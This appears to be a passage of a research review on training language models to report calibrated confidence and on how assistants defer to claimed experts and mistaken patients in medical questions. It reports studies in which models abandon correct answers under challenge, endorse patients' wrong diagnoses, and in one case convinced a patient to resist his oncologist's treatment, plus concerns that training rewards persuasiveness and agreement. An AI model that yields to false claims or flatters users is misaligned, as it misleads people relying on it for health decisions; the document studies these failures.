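| | Right answers | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination (AUC) |
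|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions like those in training* | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 |
| Squared-error reward | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 |
| *Six other sets* | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Squared-error reward | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for right answers seems to have reported close to 100% confidence on every question. Its accuracy was 63% and its calibration error was 37 points, which add up to 100, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Its calibration still improved on the training questions, because its accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already far too high. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse.

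The squared-error reward made the model's confidence much better calibrated and barely reduced its accuracy. Simply telling the other model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number cut its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the benefit came from the training.

An error of 21 points on unfamiliar subjects is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A developer who trained an assistant on trivia would need to retest its confidence on drug interactions before letting it tell a patient how confident it is.

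### A target that moves during training

A model's ability can change while it learns to describe that ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. They tested what each model could do by having it try every question five times. They counted a maths question as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were.

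The models then learned from these results in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the correct decision, either alone or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and decision, and received +1 if the decision matched the result and −1 if it didn't. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, one of the six models. The self-assessment score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both decisions equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the same one.

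| Training | Maths: self-assessment | Maths: ability kept | Science: self-assessment | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Supervised, decision only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Supervised, with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Supervised, with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

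The second row shows how training can make the labels out of date. The same network solves the questions and judges whether it can solve them, so training it to judge better can make it worse at solving them. The labels record what the model could do before training. In science, the model trained on decisions alone matched those labels more and more closely while its ability to answer the questions fell, so it was learning to describe its earlier ability rather than its current one.

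Yang and colleagues therefore measured every model's ability again after training and scored its decisions against the new results. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels changed on average, slightly fewer than the 5.4% expected from random variation between two measurements of the same model, so the old labels were still good.

Preserving the model's ability explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. When the researchers added a penalty to supervised training for straying too far from the original model, Qwen3-4B kept 97.5% of its maths ability, but its self-assessment score was only 0.66, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning. For the largest Qwen model, however, supervised training with explanations gave slightly better self-assessment in science than reinforcement learning did.

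"Solvable" is also a generous label in the maths results, because a model that gets a question right only 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). An assistant trained on such labels could learn to say it can answer questions it usually gets wrong. That may be acceptable for maths problems where someone can check the answer, but not for a patient who asks about warfarin once and acts on the answer.

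The models did learn something specific to themselves. Yang and colleagues compared the models' decisions on 722 coding problems with the models' own success and with that of an unrelated model. After allowing for the unrelated model's success, the decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the models' own success. After allowing for the models' own success, the correlation with the unrelated model's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. This fits with Zeng and colleagues' results, because a model can learn from its own test results which problems it tends to fail, and another model given the same results might learn this just as well.

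A self-assessment can also go out of date when the model changes. A small model paired with a larger model's self-assessment kept 11 percentage points more problems than it could solve, compared with a gap of 0.3 points when it used its own. A company that updates its assistant should therefore measure the assistant's abilities again, even if its old statements about them were accurate.

### Training against a listener's decisions

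A well-calibrated confidence estimate is useful only if the listener uses it well. Two methods from 2024 come closer to training models to help people rely on them appropriately, because they reward a model for its effect on a listener.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader make good forecasts. Llama 2 first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them. If 90% of the paragraphs made the same claim, the summary could state it with 90% confidence. Llama 2 learned to write like these summaries and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Another language model, acting as the reader, used Llama 2's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama 2's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to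 the true answer.

The logarithmic score is safe here because the reward depends on the true answer, not the answer the writer picks. A deliberately absurd paragraph leads the reader to assign little probability to the true answer, so it earns a very poor score.

In tests with people and simulated readers, the paragraphs led to better calibrated forecasts than those of a model trained only to be factual, with equal or better accuracy. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions. It also held for short biographies, although these may have contained fewer errors partly because their claims were vaguer, a tendency Band and colleagues note. A vague claim is easier to get right, but "some antibiotics can affect warfarin" would help the patient much less than a warning about clarithromycin.

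Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a simpler decision. One model answered trivia questions, and another, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers hid the answer itself from the listener, so that it had to judge by how confident the rest of the text sounded. Training then favoured some outcomes over others:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that the listener rejects
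2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

They then tested the method on people, leaving out questions to which the participants already knew the answer. The published counts give these rates:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 |

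This improved sorting much more than most disclaimers and hedges did. The result comes from only five people answering trivia questions, though, and from an early model, Mistral-7B. Some of the improvement may also come from the trained model saying "I don't know" more often.

The training changed the model's tone as well as its hedges. When the model was sure, it sometimes sounded rude. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that this would annoy people. A more serious danger is that rewarding a model for getting right answers accepted teaches it to be persuasive. That helps when the model judges accurately whether it is right, but on subjects where it is badly calibrated, persuasiveness could also make its wrong answers more convincing.

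The more recent methods of Damani and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reward a number or a decision, which is easier to score, but the reward doesn't depend on what a listener does with it. A developer could combine the two approaches by training the model's confidence first and then training its wording against people's decisions.

### The missing estimate of the person

All these methods concern the model's own ability. Suppose an assistant is 85% likely to be right about a drug interaction, while a patient would be right 50% of the time, a family doctor 80% and a pharmacologist 95%. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the assistant maximizes its expected reward by reporting 85% to all three. It gets no reward for knowing that it is more reliable than the patient and less reliable than the pharmacologist.

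The methods with a listener don't fill this gap, because they deliberately exclude what the listener already knows. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore their background knowledge, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their simulated listener the same instruction. This makes the effect of the wording easier to measure, but it trains the assistant for someone who has nothing else to go on, which is nearly true of the patient but not of the pharmacologist.

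Yang and colleagues' models choose which questions to hand over by judging only their own ability. This worked well with a much stronger helper. Qwen3-4B got 69% of maths questions right alone, 80% when it chose some to pass to a far larger model, and 72% when it passed on the same number at random. But a family doctor isn't a stronger helper on every question, and sending her the questions the assistant fails gains nothing if she would fail them too.

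Learning to defer comes closest to training both estimates, but it only decides who should handle a case and doesn't tell the person how she compares with the AI. Ma and colleagues' 2023 system showed people such a comparison, but it estimated only the person's accuracy and took the AI's confidence as given.

The squared-error idea extends naturally to comparison claims. Let *D* be 1 when only the assistant is right, −1 when only the person is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. If the assistant reports a gap *d*, its expected squared error is

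$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d-D)^2\big] = \big(d-\mathbb{E}[D]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(D)$$

The report doesn't affect the last term, so the best report is the average of *D*, which is the assistant's accuracy minus the user's. In the earlier example, the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, with independent errors. Only the assistant is right on 27 questions in 100, and only the user on seven, so the average is 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, the same as the difference in accuracy. As with Damani and colleagues' reward, the reward for right answers would also have to be large enough that the assistant couldn't gain by being predictably wrong.

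When the user has already given her view, it would help her more to know the chance that the assistant is right given that the two of them disagree (79% in that example). A developer could train the assistant to estimate this with the same squared-error reward, using cases in which a person had answered first. The assistant should commit to its own answer before it sees the person's, because otherwise it could avoid the disagreement by adopting that person's view.

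Either kind of training would need many questions with known answers, each answered by patients, family doctors and pharmacologists without help. Experiments that make people answer before they see advice already collect such data, but usually for one task and one kind of participant.

Calibration errors also matter more in a comparison, because they can reverse the result when the gap is small. The assistant in the example is only five points ahead of the family doctor. If its confidence is off by 21 points, as it was on unfamiliar subjects after Damani and colleagues' training, it could easily tell her that it is the better judge when she is better. An error of that size could still leave it ahead of the patient, whom it leads by 35 points.

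The person's ability also changes over time. Yang and colleagues could retest their models after training, but to keep a comparison accurate, someone would also have to retest the doctor working without the assistant.

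## How assistants treat experts and lay users

A chat assistant often learns who it is talking to from a single sentence, such as "I'm a clinical pharmacologist." That sentence should change only some parts of its answer.

### What a title should change

If a pharmacologist says that a patient's kidneys work normally, the assistant should defer to her, because she has seen the results and it hasn't. It can also skip explaining what warfarin does, and it should leave the prescribing to her. But if she says that clarithromycin doesn't affect warfarin, the assistant would be sycophantic to withdraw its correct warning because of her job.

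*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false. Researchers can apply this definition because they know the right answer, but an assistant in a real conversation may not. The user's profession, if stated truthfully, is then evidence about who is right. With the accuracies used earlier for yes-or-no questions (85% for the assistant, 50% for patients, 80% for family doctors and 95% for pharmacologists) and independent errors, the assistant is right in 85% of its disagreements with patients, 59% with family doctors and 23% with pharmacologists. An assistant that never deferred to pharmacologists would therefore be wrong in most of its disagreements with them.

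However, users can claim expertise they don't have. If half of the people who say they are pharmacologists are patients who are guessing, the assistant is right in 68% of its disagreements with the whole group, because the patients contradict it more often than the real pharmacologists do. The assistant can't verify a user's title, but it can ask why the user disagrees and weigh that reason instead.

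### Tests that vary the user's title

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) varied who the user claimed to be while keeping the medical question and the user's false claim the same. They ran 1.2 million trials with 500 questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In some trials the user made the false claim along with the question, and in others the user challenged the model after it had answered correctly.

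| Claimed role | Model gave in after a challenge | Model gave in when the claim came with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.05% | 2.01% |
| Nurse | 5.77% | 2.24% |
| Medical student | 8.15% | 2.98% |
| Physician | 9.01% | 2.91% |

The models abandoned about four more correct answers per 100 challenges when the challenger was supposedly a physician rather than a layperson. They also deferred to students more than to nurses, so their deference didn't match qualifications very closely.

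The averages combine very different results from individual models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in to 9.8% of challenges from laypeople and 20.8% from physicians, while the rates for GPT-OSS-120B were only 0.3% and 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample.

The models' ignorance explains little of this. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the rate after a challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. Invented guidelines raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% when they came with the question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when they came as part of a later challenge. The two models that wrote out their reasoning spent more of it assessing the user's claim and evidence when the guidelines came in a challenge.

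*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) conflicts less with the finding about titles than it seems to. The models it tested agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4 points in any model. A change of four points is small next to 64% but would nearly double a rate of 5%. "Advanced" is also a much weaker credential than "board-certified physician".

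Assistants may defer less to users who claim expertise than to sources described as reliable. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with a wrong answer attached. Sometimes the answer came from a user who claimed to be "a domain expert", and sometimes from a "verified source". When it came from the source, seven of the models abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had otherwise got right. The source had more effect than the expert in most models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

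Kumar and Chopra then looked for patterns of internal activity that went with each kind of cue and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the "source" pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the "user" pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Training a model to resist self-declared experts may therefore leave it almost as easily swayed as before by a web page that a patient pastes into the chat.

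People also reveal their expertise through the way they ask. A pharmacologist might ask how strong the evidence for an interaction is, while a patient might ask what to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested a similar contrast with business data that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pointed out specific problems such as confounding in 92% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for an academic examination, but in 7% to 18% when it asked for management advice based on the same data.

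The academic prompt told the models to consider causal relationships, so their caution was partly a response to instructions. Still, the managers needed the warning more. When asked to reconsider the causal relationships, the models added the warning to 71% to 100% of the answers that had lacked it, so they could have given it the first time. Okumura didn't vary the user's expertise, but the result suggests that lay users could get fewer warnings than experts simply because they ask for a decision.

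### Patients who are sure of the wrong diagnosis

Most people who ask about their health have no medical title, but many have a theory about what is wrong. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play patients in 1,273 exam cases. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a wrong answer, stressed the details that supported it and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

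| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, o1-mini makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points when the patient held a mistaken belief. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong in 75% of these consultations, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, so it endorsed the patient's mistake about 61% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about 16% of the time.

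Telling the models to watch for bias helped some and harmed others. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Having a second model, o1-mini, read the conversation and make the diagnosis worked better (last column). Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating conversation from judgment. A simpler explanation is that o1-mini was better at diagnosis. It scored 85.1% when it talked to the biased patients itself, and was less accurate when it read another model's conversation.

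All six models are old, and the patients were unusually stubborn. The patients also described their history differently in the two versions, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a misleading history rather than from the models agreeing with the patients.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, avoided that problem by keeping the medical facts fixed. They open with the case of Joe Riley, a leukaemia patient whose AI had wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication that his oncologist's treatment would worsen. His son consulted two doctors whose research the AI had cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley gave in too late and died of the cancer.

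In the experiment, nine models read 1,391 cases and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis three times without adding any information. The models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right answer. The newest models did this less often with close alternatives (10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna). When the patient named a disease that doesn't exist, Sonnet 5 never adopted it, Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B adopted it in half.

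How patients argued made a large difference. Patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had always dismissed them persuaded the models 43% of the time. Even when patients expressed doubt without suggesting another diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations.

Many of the first diagnoses were wrong, so a change isn't always a mistake, and the loss of accuracy is a better measure of harm. On exam-style cases with a close alternative, the loss ranged from 11 to 32 points, and was about 12 points for both Sonnet 5 and Luna. The models' stated confidence offered limited protection. When MedGemma-27B had given a diagnosis its highest confidence, it still dropped that diagnosis in 1.9% of conversations where the patient asked a neutral question and in 26.7% where the patient expressed doubt. So a patient whose assistant says "I'm very sure" can't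 assume it will still be sure after she objects.

### The disappearing disclaimer

An assistant that doesn't know who is asking could tell everyone that it isn't a doctor, but few models still do. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%.

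The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It added disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so the woman on warfarin would hardly ever have seen one. For medical images, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone added disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%.

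They also counted only statements about the AI's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor. That advice was still common in 2025. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patients' questions to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers referred the patient to a professional. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were more urgent. Disclaimers also still appear in some settings. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain, from models that included ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

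The argument that the decline in disclaimers is a loss rests on lay users. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou worry that people will mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab warns that missing disclaimers can make people trust answers too easily. The old disclaimers also gave some hint of how serious a case was, because models added them more often when images showed signs of cancer or pneumonia than when they looked healthier.

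An answer about a serious case isn't necessarily unreliable. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its answers were potentially harmful. In most experiments with readers, general warnings did little to help people tell good answers from bad. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a similar result for warnings about sycophancy, which changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

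Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou also found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, which they treat as a safety concern. If disclaimers are meant to warn of errors, a more accurate model should need fewer.

Losing the sentence itself seems to matter little as long as the referrals remain. However, Reis and colleagues' raters thought a third of the questions were suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, and three of the four models usually told even those patients to see a professional. A patient who is told to see a professional about every rash may not take the advice seriously when she asks about warfarin.

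### Benchmarks for conduct

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests more directly whether assistants adapt to their users. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a separate marking scheme that awards points for what a good reply should include and deducts them for what it should avoid. A language model does the marking. One group of conversations tests whether the assistant recognises a professional or a lay user and adjusts its reply to suit them. Another tests whether it expresses doubt when this is justified.

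OpenAI's o3 scored 60% overall when the benchmark came out. That score combines many skills, so a model could gain points for accuracy and lose them for talking down to a nurse. The professionals and lay users also ask different questions, so even the tailoring score can't show whether both would get the same facts if they asked the same question.

HumanAgencyBench tests how well AI assistants support user agency, using 500 simulated messages for each of six kinds of conduct. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models. OpenAI's o3 grades each reply, starting at ten points and subtracting points according to a fixed list of deductions. For example, a reply loses seven points if it gives the answer to a student who asked for help without being told the answer.

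| Conduct | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd preference, such as for palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
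| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62% to 81% on clarifying questions, far above most older ones. But Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24% on social boundaries, compared with around 90% for Claude 3.5 models. All these models are now more than a year old, so the differences are more useful than the rankings.

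o3's grading is reasonable but not precise. In a comparison with 468 human raters, its agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, since people disagree a good deal about what supports someone's agency.

Part of that disagreement may be about who is asking. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question. A pharmacologist who leaves a patient's kidney function out of a question may want to see the general answer first, while a patient may not know that kidney function matters. The benchmark scores the assistant the same in both cases.

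### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and for users handing the AI either moral judgments or decisions and actions that depend on personal values. They don't count deference as harmful in itself, and mention trust in medical professionals as an example of normal deference.

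A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations irrelevant to these risks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 5% of conversations about health and 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

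Sharma, McCain and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since few people tell a chatbot that it misled them.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the 5% and 8% figures depend on telling those two apart. Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to rating errors. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

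In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and some may have good reasons to want a decision made for them. But a company that trains its assistant on such ratings could teach it to agree with the patient about her antibiotic, because she would probably like that more than a warning.

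The published rates are broken down by topic, not by the user's expertise, so they can't show whether professionals are safer. Users who treated Claude as an authority most often treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser. In most of the clusters with distorted beliefs, Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already thought rather than inventing anything, and that could happen to a pharmacologist as easily as to a patient.

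### A matched test for comparison claims

An assistant could do well on all these tests and still tell a pharmacologist that it knows more about warfarin than she does. Researchers could check for this by asking it the same question while posing as a layperson, a generalist and a specialist, then comparing the replies.

Researchers would first need a few hundred questions with agreed answers, and the scores of patients, family doctors and pharmacologists who answered them without help. They would then give the assistant three versions of each question, differing only in the sentence about who is asking. None of the users would offer an opinion, so the assistant would have no reason to change its facts or its confidence. Here is what good replies about clarithromycin and warfarin might contain if the assistant is right 85% of the time on such questions.

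| | Patient | Family doctor | Pharmacologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fact | Clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin's effect | The same | The same |
| Stated confidence | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Explanation | What the bleeding risk means, and its signs | How other antibiotics compare with an extra blood test | The mechanism, and how good the evidence is |
| Next step | Call the doctor or a pharmacist before the next dose | Check kidney function and the other drugs | Check the assumptions behind the advice |
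| Comparison claim | "I do much better than most patients on these questions" | "I do slightly better than most family doctors" | "Most specialists do better than I do" |

Graders who don't know which version they are reading would record each of these parts. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so researchers would need to run each version several times and count a difference between users only if it is larger than the difference between runs. They could also check the assistant's claims about relative ability against the measured gaps in accuracy.

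A follow-up message should then challenge the assistant, and half of these challenges should be right. Ping and colleagues used only false challenges, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. The researchers could then calculate RAIR and RSR for the assistant, treating the user's objection as the advice. If changing only the user's title changes either rate, the assistant is responding to status as well as to the content of the objection. Some deference to status is sensible when the assistant is unsure, but very little is when it has the verified answer available.

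The second stage would test the replies on real patients, family doctors and pharmacologists. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. A reply that seems well judged to a grader may still mislead a patient. Participants would answer each question before and after reading a reply, to show how often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Some readers in each group should get a reply written for another group. Otherwise, if the pharmacologists did better, nobody could tell whether the tailored reply or their own expertise was the reason.

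Tailoring could easily backfire. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that citations, structure and an assured tone can make a model seem more authoritative than it is. A technical explanation might persuade a specialist to accept an error she would have caught in plain language, even if the stated confidence is the same.

Specialists would also be the hardest group to study. A pharmacologist who answers 95% of 20 questions correctly makes one mistake, so the assistant has less than one chance on average to correct her. A patient who answers half of them correctly gives it eight or nine chances. The researchers would need ten times as many pharmacologists as patients to measure equally well how often each group accepts correct advice.

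Even a large version of this test would miss a lot. Questions with agreed answers exclude those that specialists argue about, such as whether to change the antibiotic or add a blood test. They also exclude decisions that depend on the user's values, which carried some of the highest risks in the Claude conversations. A typed title is a crude signal of expertise, since most users never state one and the assistant has to guess from how they write. With only one challenge per question, the test also couldn't show how the assistant responds when a frightened patient asks for the tenth time whether she can just take the tablets.
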